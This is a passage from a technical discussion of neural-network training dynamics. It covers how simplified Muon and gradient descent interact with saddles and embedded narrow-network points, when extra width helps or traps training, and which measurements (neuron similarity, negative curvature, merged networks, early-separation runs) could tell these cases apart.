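Simplified Muon bypasses the saddles in the theory of Dragutinović and colleagues, and its learning time barely depends on the starting distance. Its updates do not shrink with the gradient, so making the initial weights a thousand times smaller hardly changes the learning time. The theory leaves out the momentum and the approximate calculation of each update that ordinary Muon uses.

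These optimisers cannot separate two identical neurons with the same training history, because they give both neurons the same update.

### Conditions that favour each view

Extra width is most likely to help if splitting neurons turns a narrow network's minimum into a strict saddle with strong negative curvature. Training then leaves the saddle quickly, especially if noise moves the split neurons apart or the optimiser takes large steps despite small gradients. Initial weights of ordinary size also help because they keep the network away from the origin.

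Embedded points are more likely to slow or trap training if they remain minima in the larger network, or if several consecutive layers start with small weights. A high learning rate with small batches can also hold similar neurons together. Whether a delay matters depends on the length of the run. A plateau of 138,000 steps is minor in a run of ten million steps, but a run of 100,000 steps would end while still on the plateau.

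Embedded points can guide training only if the network's parameters stay near each one long enough for the network to learn the corresponding simple function, and still have time to escape. Small initial weights and ordinary gradient descent make this more likely if the strengths of the directions in the data are far enough apart. Muon makes it less likely. Noise can help by keeping neurons similar, or hinder by separating them too early.

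To find out which of these happens in large models, researchers would have to record several things throughout training:

1. **Similarity between neurons.** In each layer, they would compare both the input and output weights of neurons, and do the same for attention heads.
2. **The gradient and the most negative curvature.** They would measure both on a large, fixed sample of the training data. Even a short Lanczos run can give a useful estimate of the most negative eigenvalue.
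3. **The direction of escape.** If an embedded point is responsible for a plateau, the eigenvector of that eigenvalue should mainly separate similar neurons or activate spare ones.
4. **The merged network.** After merging similar neurons, they would check whether the narrower network has nearly the same outputs and a small gradient. This would show whether the large network is close to an embedded point.
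5. **The effect of leaving early.** From the same checkpoint, they would continue one run unchanged and another with the similar neurons moved slightly apart.

The last comparison would be the most informative. If separating the neurons shortened a plateau without affecting the final result, the embedded point had only delayed training. If it led to a lower final training loss, the point was probably trapping the network. If both runs reached the same training loss but the one with separated neurons did worse on new data, staying near the embedded point had improved generalization. To test whether width helps, researchers would also train narrow networks on the same data and check whether the wide network gets below the losses where the narrow ones stay stuck.
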